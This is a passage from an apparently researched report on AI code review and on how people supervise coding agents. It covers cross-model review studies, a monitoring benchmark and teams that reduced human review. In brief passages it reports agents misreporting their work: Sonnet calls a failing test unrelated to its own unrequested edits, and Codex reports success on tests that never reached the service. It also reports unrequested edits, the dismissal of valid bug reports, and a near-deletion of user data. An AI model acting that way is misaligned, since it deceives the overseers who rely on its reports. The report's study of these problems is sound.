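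The easiest change is to have the model review code in a fresh context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they judge their own patches as more correct and less risky than they otherwise would. As a result, they approved more insecure code, especially when the patch came from an earlier turn in the same conversation.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to isolate the effect of using a different model as the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed these files in 900 sessions under ten conditions. The table shows the conditions in which the review prompt contained only the file. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is low if either is low.

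| Reviewer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in the same conversation | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

Only the second pass in the same conversation differed from the fresh Claude session by more than chance could explain. GPT-5.4's lead came from the tutorials and scripts. On code, the fresh Claude session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%, or 37.2% when it also saw the original request. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

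One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed the same errors more often than independent reviewers would have, since an independent pair would have found about 96. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only two more errors.

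The data have serious weaknesses. Claude Code transcribed the same-model reviews into files and kept no raw output, so nobody can check them. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The three runs of fresh Claude reviews varied widely under identical conditions, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. All the material was in Korean, and the program that matched findings to errors compared Korean keywords. But in the run behind the combined results, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

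*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 as reviewers of their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft solution, then returned a final program without being able to run anything. Hidden tests graded both the draft and the final program.

| Author of the draft | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude | Passed after review by Codex |
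|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review improved the drafts of Codex, the weaker model, but Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse, so using a different model as the reviewer was not enough to improve the code. Codex also gained 13 points by reviewing its own drafts, which is most of what Claude's review added. No combination beat Claude alone, which cost $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 for a Codex draft with a Claude review. On these problems, a team would have done better to let the stronger model write the code.

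The setup probably exaggerates the harm. The reviewer always had to output a complete program, so it could rewrite code instead of approving it. In some of the cases, Xiang and colleagues saw Codex replace working designs while Claude tended to repair one detail, but they didn't count how often each happened. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, working on contest problems that fit in one file.

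Evidence from products that mix models doesn't settle the question either. GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its command-line agent in April 2026. With GPT-5.4 reviewing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of difficult real-world tasks. GitHub didn't report a run with a second Sonnet session as the reviewer, so the gain could come from having any reviewer. Since May, Claude has also reviewed sessions that use GPT models, according to GitHub (2026).

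Similarity between models may matter more than who made them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking their own solutions, or those of a model in the same family, are biased towards accepting wrong ones. Models from other families helped more, but they helped less the more their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. This is the best evidence for using a different model as the reviewer, provided that it is also good at reviewing.

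### One developer's logs

In Paddo's routine, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews changes that Claude has already reviewed, and Claude then checks each new finding against the code. There were 51 such reviews between 20 September and 27 October 2026. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Claude discarded about a quarter of the findings as wrong.

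Codex and Grok independently found a bug that would have counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another bug let one user read another user's files, similar to the web shop's leak.

Paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark", for several reasons. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request. Claude had reviewed at medium effort. Some commits were added between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs didn't exist yet when Claude reviewed the code. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample.

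The logs also contain no comparison with a second Claude review. Song's second fresh Claude review found errors that the first had missed, and another Claude review might have done the same here. The result is also uncertain because Claude judged the reported bugs, and it may have dismissed real ones for the same reason it overlooked them earlier. Still, 44 serious bugs in about ten changes are enough reason to try a second model on code that handles money or private data. The trial costs little, and a team can count how many serious bugs the second model finds in its own code.

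### When acting on a review breaks correct code

When an agent handles review comments, it makes an edit for nearly every finding, and each edit can break something. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline run on real software tasks, in which one agent writes a change, another reviews it and a third, the fixer, acts on the comments. Review changed the average test score by no more than chance could explain, and the score stayed exactly the same in over 70% of trials.

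In one task, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values, and the reviewer asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which nobody had asked for. When a test then failed, Sonnet said the failure was unrelated to its changes and submitted the work.

To see how common this is, Imbue took 15 tasks on which the code already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight, and on six of those it suggested adding tests. After the fixers acted on the comments, the code for one of the 15 tasks was worse. Fifteen tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that a reasonable comment on correct code can lead to a bug.

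Imbue gave fixers either the reviewer's full reasoning (more than 6,000 characters) or a summary (fewer than 1,000), and the longer comments led to larger edits.

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

In one task, Sonnet, given only the summary, fixed all three reported problems in four lines, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. Given the full reasoning, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests.

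This seems to conflict with BOBA-Bench, where agents repaired more mistakes when they knew which tests had failed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) also found that feedback from an outside checker, with the location of each violation, raised repair rates by 43 to 48 percentage points. But the feedback in both cases was short and came from a program, while a long analysis by a model contains guesses that a weaker fixer may build on. A maintainer who passes comments to an agent should probably include the location and the observed failure, and leave out any long analysis.

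As a remedy, Imbue changed the fixer's instruction from fixing every issue to fixing issues "when you are confident the fix is correct". All the softer wordings Imbue tried stopped Sonnet's worst regressions but made little difference to Opus.

Agents also edit code when there is nothing to fix. *Fixed or Deleted?* reports that agents working alone usually edited the code when asked to review a change that had no defects. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When they first had to record which claims about the code they had tested, the range fell to 23% to 50%, and one model's task completion rate rose from 55% to 70%.

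Telling an agent to stand firm is a worse remedy. One model given such rules left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work.

### Reviews that never finish

A reviewer asked for another round has to answer even if it has already reported the obvious problems. In Song's earlier *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round raised the real errors found per file from 2.64 to 3.03 and false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47. Song no longer relies on that paper's conclusions, but repeated review again scored worst in the later data. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews of up to ten rounds. Most models got worse as the rounds went on, partly because they stopped mentioning defects that nobody had fixed.

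Repeated prompting can also lead a coding agent to undo its own changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents that had recognised their code as finished went back to editing it, removing code they had added a few turns earlier and restoring code they had deleted.

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* follows one run in detail. An agent had to make an application confirm a user's password and current e-mail address before changing the address. It built the confirmation correctly but left in place an older route that changed the address without a check. The security reviewer noticed the older route in the first round.

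The agent then made the old route reject any request that contained an e-mail address. That broke other parts of the application, which routinely sent the whole user record. Repairing this reopened the hole, and in the second round four reviewers reported it. One wanted the program to reject the address, another to strip it from the request, and a third to ignore it. The agent never found a change that satisfied all three. The process stopped at its limit of three rounds with the hole still open and 37 findings unresolved, seven of them serious enough to block the merge.

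Contrast Security, which sells security tools, describes a single run and says most of its runs end cleanly. The danger is that a pipeline looks the same whether it stops because the code is fixed or because it has run out of rounds. The company suggests handing the change to a person if the number of blocking findings hasn't fallen between the last two rounds.

Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Alongside this limit, paddo mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds overnight.

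### Settling a disputed finding

The UT Austin course slides *Models should verify each other* propose rules for two agents that disagree. The reviewer can read the project but can't edit it or see the author's diagnosis. The author must answer every finding exactly once, and the evidence required depends on the type of claim.

| Reviewer's claim | What the author must do | In the export example |
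|---|---|---|
| There is a bug at this line | Reproduce the failure, fix it and add a test, or refute the claim | Export as two customers and compare the files |
| A test is missing | Add it, or cite the test that covers the case | Name the existing two-customer test |
| The goal or an assumption is unsafe | Stop and let a person decide | Ask whether partner firms may receive customers' names |
| The same blocking bug remains at the last round | State the exact disagreement and hand it to a person | Show the maintainer the query and both arguments |

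In the slides' words, reaching the limit on rounds "does not certify" the change.

Reproducing a bug before fixing it would prevent many needless edits, because an agent that can't make the code fail has no reason to change it. Anthropic's `/ship` command, which looks after an open pull request, follows a looser version of this rule. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command fixes only the findings it judges valid and checks comments from another company's bot against the code. The agent that wrote the code still makes that judgement, so it can dismiss a real bug.

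*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence helps a reviewer. When reviewers received structured evidence that nobody had checked, they caught more defective patches but also rejected more correct ones. When they received the results of the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both counts, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better. A team with complete official tests hardly needs a reviewer, so this result is an upper limit on how much evidence can help. It still suggests that a maintainer will often gain more by giving the current reviewer something to run than by paying for a larger one.

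Nobody can tell which reviewers are worth using without scoring them. Paddo reports that Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score rises. Paddo admits that he or she has never scored Grok against Codex and likes Grok because "it disagrees".

Testing a reviewer on past incidents measures only its recall, so the test set also needs correct changes. After the leak, the web shop's maintainer could keep both the export function that returned every customer's orders and the corrected version. A useful reviewer objects to the query in the first and does not object to the second.

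## What do human supervisors do, and can they keep up?

When a second model flags a change, such as a query that exports every customer's orders, a person still has to read the objection, judge it and decide whether to merge. The same person usually writes the request, sets the agent's permissions and deals with any problems the review misses. As agents write more code, supervisors have more of this work to do in the same number of hours.

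### Seven stages and the loops between them

Park and colleagues had each of the 19 developers think aloud while working for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project. The tasks ranged from fixing order bugs in trading software to adding sound effects to a game. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents, and the researchers combined the diagrams with their own observations.

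| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as success, often over several drafts | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Wait, review, or stop the run and plan again |
| Wait | Does something else, such as planning work for another agent | Monitor or review |
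| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries the feature, usually in several passes | Teach, manual fix, or the next task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what is wrong or missing | Monitor or wait, then review again |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review again |
| Update assets (optional) | Adds the lesson to an instruction file or other document | The next plan |

In Sheridan's account, a supervisor makes a plan and translates it into commands for the machine. A coding agent can act on the plan itself, so the developers put their effort into writing it well. For the Export button, the maintainer might write the plan, answer e-mail while the agent works, then download a file and find another customer's orders in it. Telling the agent about this starts another round of work and review. Adding the rule to CLAUDE.md should spare the maintainer from explaining it again for the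 accountants' version.

The diagrams may resemble Sheridan's model partly because the researchers explained it before the developers drew anything. The 40-minute sessions also can't show how people supervise an overnight run.

Park and colleagues read 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. A third of these (366) concerned reviewing finished work, and only 7% (73) concerned watching the agent. People don't necessarily write most about what takes most of their time, and the researchers had picked threads with many such passages. Still, many of these developers try to save effort later by planning more carefully. One advises writing a single line before the agent starts: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes".

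### Four rules of thumb for reviewing

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also rarely watched their agents. They mostly delegated small tasks, so there was little to watch, and stepping in often didn't help. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, and that it was better to stop the run, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Planning was hard because the developers didn't know in advance how much to tell the agent. "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code," one said. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program just to change something like a font size. After each correction, they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

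The developers coped by relying on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan is good, the agent's work is good.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the result and the agent's summary will reveal any problem.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably see these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything an agent does. But the rules are least reliable where supervisors most need them. *ANCHOR* showed that agents often depart from detailed requirements, so an agent can have a sound plan and still do poor work. Passing tests are some evidence if a person has checked the tests, as one interviewee required, but they prove little when the agent wrote them, as in BOBA-Bench. A quick look also wouldn't reveal the leak in the export.

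The fourth rule led one developer to release a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although models tend to make the same mistakes.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now handle much longer tasks, so reading every line is less realistic.

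### Losing track of the code

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Their most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21), followed by losing their understanding of the code (12), security holes (10) and agents that work from outdated or wrong information (9).

The top two worries are connected. A maintainer who knows that every other page of the web shop filters orders by customer may notice that the export doesn't, but one who has never read those pages has nothing to compare it with. Colleagues also rely on a maintainer's knowledge of the code. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study reads every line because others make decisions in meetings based on what he or she says the code does.

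Review used to be one of the ways people learned about code they hadn't written. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Questions about what the code was for or why it worked that way made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on code written by people, but 17% on code written by agents. Perhaps reviewers don't expect a useful answer from an agent, or perhaps they care less about its reasons. Either way, they probably learn less about the project.

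Some developers in the Reddit threads try to maintain their understanding of the code by reading it while the agent works, writing the hardest parts themselves, or giving the agent pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) to fill in. One periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head". Park and colleagues didn't test whether such habits preserve understanding, and they all take time that the agent was supposed to save.

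### Deciding when to interrupt a person

In the Hedwig survey of 21 developers, 11 wanted the agent to consult them at key milestones, and 2 wanted it to consult them only when something risky or unexpected came up. Fixed settings don't suit these preferences well, because the same person may want to approve every change to a payment function but none to the documentation.

Hedwig is a command-line agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that adjusts how freely it acts based on the developer's earlier decisions. It sorts the developer's written rules into hard constraints and softer guidance. Ordinary software enforces the constraints, such as never writing to the folder with the live system's settings, regardless of the model's output. The guidance, such as reusing existing functions, goes into the model's prompt when relevant.

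A small statistical model then scores each action that the hard constraints allow. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it affects, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the researchers' demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead without notifying the developer. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but appears in a summary for the developer to inspect later. If the score is below 0.20, Hedwig stops and prompts the developer for a decision.

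Every answer changes the weights. If the web shop's maintainer refuses several changes to order queries, Hedwig becomes more likely to ask about the next one. The maintainer can also withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting it elsewhere.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 edits in total, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. A judge model decided that the cautious developer would want to approve four of the edits. Hedwig asked about all four and two more. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in CLAUDE.md, asked about only two. The permissive developer needed no questions, and Claude Code asked none, but Hedwig asked four. The researchers ran each condition once and haven't yet tried Hedwig with real users.

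Learning from approvals works only if people think before they approve. Hedwig relaxes some of its checks for anyone who has approved at least 90% of its actions, and Claude Code's users approved a larger share of permission prompts than that. If people treated Hedwig's questions the same way, most would soon get the looser settings, including those who had stopped reading the questions. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might correct for this, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

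### What happened when pull requests doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

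More people were also submitting code, so the total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each one. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company turned to automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows roughly where the extra work went, scaled to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

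| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and nearly all the additional code went through with an approval without comments or with no human review.

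This did not visibly raise the revert rate, which fell slightly. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, but a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem. The web shop's leak would not appear in the revert rate until a customer complained. He and colleagues also warn that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the rate. They estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

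Bug fixes per developer rose more steeply, 2.6-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a rise in new bugs. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but that their measures can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

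This was close to a best case for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. After accounting for company-wide changes, the researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to AI use, and they are more certain that there was a rise than of its size.

### Do people look less closely at agents' work?

Humans seem to review few of the pull requests that agents submit to public repositories. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61%, only automated review for another 23%, and some human participation in 16%.

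Much of this reflects which projects use agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents' work and 30.8% for people's. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed style check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues had to count pull requests without comments as unreviewed, so their figures leave out silent approvals. At the company that doubled its output, about half of all pull requests were approved silently.

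*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Reviews also became much less detailed. By June 2026, reviewers wrote comments on AI-assisted code at 36% of the early 2024 rate per thousand lines, and on other code at 46% of that rate.

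Other results point the opposite way. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed code written by agents than when they reviewed code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

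These findings make different comparisons, which helps reconcile them. Agents' code gets about as much human attention as people's code from the same period, or slightly more. But both kinds now get less attention than code did before agents were common. The most likely explanation is that reviewing agents' output takes up time that people used to spend reviewing other people's code.

Several things blur the comparison:

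- Comments per thousand lines fall when pull requests get longer, even if reviewers spend as long on each one.
- Automated reviewers may now make routine comments that people used to make.
- Some code that shows no trace of AI probably had AI help anyway.
- Zhong and colleagues could study only conversations that someone had started, so the pull requests that nobody questioned are missing.

A long conversation isn't always a careful review. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then admitted that it couldn't, and the reviewer ended up complaining about the offer.

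Reviewers may also get used to approving changes, as Anthropic's paid testers did with permission prompts. None of these studies of pull requests measured whether individual reviewers catch fewer known flaws over time, so fewer comments could come from habit, overload or justified trust in better code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of reviews with comments stayed at three a month, which fits overload better than habit because inattentive reviewers would presumably have commented less in total. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such repository studies reveal little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes. A team could test this by slipping a few known flaws into pull requests on a test branch and recording how many its reviewers find each month.

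### Can a model pick out the decisions that matter?

If people can examine only a small part of an agent's work, a tool that chose the right part would be worth a lot. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether models can do this. It has three tests, each with 100 cases:

- Requirements are missing from a project's specification, and the monitoring model has to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer covers.
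- The code contains five planted changes that contradict the specification but pass all existing tests.
- The model reads the log of a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked about.

In one example of the last kind, an agent cleaning up a session was about to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

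The researchers gave eight models either the original material or a reorganised version. For session logs, a program makes the reorganised version without using a model. It groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's reply, and links every item to its place in the log. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are two judge models' ratings of how well each answer matched the known one.

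| Task | Original material, worst to best model | Reorganised, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Explain planted changes | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Identify the decision in a session | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

The models had more help than a real monitor would, because their instructions stated that each session contained such a decision and that each altered project contained exactly five changes. They also did worse on longer material. With the original logs, three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. Reorganising the logs raised the figure for the longest third to about 53%.

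Sun and colleagues ran a further test in which only half the cases needed the user's attention. For session logs, three models produced these results:

| Model | Needed attention and flagged, original log (%) | Flagged needlessly, original log (%) | Needed attention and flagged, reorganised (%) | Flagged needlessly, reorganised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 88 | 94 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 40 | 58 | 30 |
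| GLM-5.3 | 46 | 36 | 54 | 16 |

With the original logs, none of the three did much better than chance. Luna flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 improved a lot with the reorganised logs, from a Youden index of 0.10 to 0.38, although each percentage is based on only 50 sessions. If one session in ten contained a decision that needed attention, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 of every 100 sessions. About 5 of those flags would be correct, and it would miss nearly half of the sessions that needed attention.

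Better search alone won't fix this. In every failure the researchers examined on reorganised session logs, the model had been shown the relevant events but failed to recognise their importance. Newer models may judge better, but the eight tested did not include the GPT-6 series or Claude Opus 5.5.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex, so that it had to check its evidence before reporting, and compared its results on five tasks with and without the check. In one task, Codex had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. Without the check, it reported success after four tests passed. With the check, it found and told the user that the tests had reused a stored response and the program had never contacted the service. The researchers ran each version once, on tasks they had adapted from known failures, and they haven't measured whether people who receive such warnings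 make better decisions.

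## What happened where teams cut human review?

At the company that doubled its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of them because they ran out of time. Other teams have cut human review on purpose and described the results. Their accounts cover several months of work on real products, but the figures come from the people who ran the projects, and nobody built the same product with full review for comparison.

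### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

The OpenAI team that had Codex write a whole product began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, Lopopolo reported a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed most of that work, and the team later grew to seven. They averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At nearly 700 lines per pull request, that is over 2,000 lines a day for each engineer, which is too much to read closely while also directing agents.

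People on the team may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and responds to their comments until they all approve. It often merges the change too. The engineers choose the work, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. Codex is supposed to bring in a person only when a decision needs judgement, so it has to recognise such decisions. The models in AgentMonBench did this badly.

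Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and structure. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex build it. The team spent Fridays, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code and still couldn't keep up, so background agents took over the work.

Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, some daily, and the team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. Lopopolo acknowledges that the product sometimes breaks, but gives no figures for breakages, reverted changes or bugs that users found. The account shows that a small team can build and run a useful product this way, but it can't show how many faults human review would have prevented, especially as the team more than doubled and the agents gained new tools during the same five months.

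The team also doesn't know where human judgement helps most. This matters because the team has made review optional, so its engineers have to decide which changes to review.

### How the Claude Code team reduced human review

Anthropic's Claude Code team gradually cut back human review. Willison (2026) interviewed two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first, people reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring this for groups of files where automated review was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues". Critical parts, such as the system prompt, kept a code owner, a person who must approve any change to them.

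The team's director of engineering, Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, listed the areas where it still wanted human experts in June: legal risk, security-sensitive code and product decisions. By October, Claude wrote about 90% of the code, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang described this process:

| Layer | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context | Software and Claude |
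| CI | Style and type checks, tests on several platforms, build and packaging | Software, which blocks the merge after a failure |
| Model review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding | Claude (open findings block the merge) |
| Security review | A separate pass looks for security problems | Claude (open findings block the merge) |
| Approval | A classifier rates the risk and asks for zero, one or two human approvals | The classifier, then any people it asks for |
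| Merge queue | The checks run again on the newest version of the main code with the change added | Software |
| Staged release | Anthropic's staff try the change first, behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off), and the version for cautious users gets it last | The team |
| Recovery | The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, then repair the change, switch it off or revert it | People |

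The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many approvals and comments people give and how long changes wait for a person. It also watches reverts and incidents, because if those rise, "we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it". OpenAI's Fridays are an example of this.

Anthropic's review product leaves approval to developers. In the October process, however, a change to Claude Code can reach the main code without human approval if the classifier rates its risk low enough.

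Some changes need a person's approval whatever the classifier decides. Paddo lists billing, the automatic updater and CI files, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These choices are sensible because a billing mistake can cost customers money, a broken updater may be unable to deliver its own fix, and a change to CI can weaken the other checks.

For the web shop, a rule of this kind would be safer than a classifier alone, because a person would have to approve every change that reads orders, however small. The Export button is a small change to one page, and a classifier might well label it harmless. The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) makes a similar objection to Anthropic's tiers in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, asking how often the classifier misses a small change that rests on shaky old code.

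### More merges and a lower share of reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. Osmani, Lunt and Wang present this as evidence that the process works, and it is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

However, the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by a fifth, for example from 30 among 1,000 changes to 36 among 2,000. Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

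Other things changed around the same time that could also have lowered the share of changes that were reverted. In July, Wu called the new model Fable "a totally different step change improvement", and stronger models probably write fewer faulty changes, whoever reviews them. The mix of work may also have changed. By July, Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. It can watch a channel for bug reports and submit fixes without anyone starting a session. Wu still recommends Claude Code for the most complex tasks. If small bug fixes grew as a share of all changes over the summer, the reverted share would fall even without better review.

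Agents also handle much of the work between the first review and the merge. Osmani describes authors returning to a pull request to find that an agent has already addressed a reviewer's comment. This saves the author an interruption, but it also lets the writing and reviewing agents work for a long time without human involvement.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a pull request that went through more than 50 review rounds overnight, the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. In a large codebase, a reviewer can keep finding issues in existing code for a very long time.

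The team's limit of three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change, can leave real bugs unfixed. Paddo has no limit, and in one large pull request each round found more bugs in how refunds worked. Many were real, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. Stopping after three rounds would have left some of the real ones in place unless the author's rethink removed them.

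### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

The Claude Code team's most disputed claim is that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase and nobody needs one. The lack of a complete model is hardly controversial: Shihipar told Willison that "no one knows every branching part of the codebase", and this was true of large programs long before coding agents. claudenews objects to the claim that nobody needs one, arguing that usually getting by without a full understanding is different from never needing it.

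In its October post, the team lists shared understanding as one of the two purposes of code review, but it now gets much of its context from Claude. Fung writes that engineers with a question about a piece of code used to find whoever wrote it, but now ask Claude first.

If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team needs a way to notice when an explanation is wrong, and claudenews found no convincing account of how it would. mabl's *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026) adds that the problem appears later, when something breaks and the person responsible "has nothing in their head to debug from". The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", but ownership helps little during an outage if the owner never understood the change. InfoQ's *Comprehension as an Architectural Characteristic* goes furthest, arguing that nobody can safely develop a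 system that people don't understand.

Others think reading code is mostly a waste of time. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) says he no longer reads code, except for "truly critical infrastructure". He defines the task and its limits, and agents produce evidence that the work is correct. Another model then checks this evidence and answers his questions about any exceptions.

Neither side offers measurements. The critics are probably right that understanding matters, but most decisions don't require a complete mental model of the program. To catch the leak in the web shop, a reviewer needs to know one rule about customers' data and check one query against it. Somebody still has to know which rules apply across the whole program, and a team that stops reading its own code may gradually lose the people who do. That loss would be hard to detect from a few months of revert figures.

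### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

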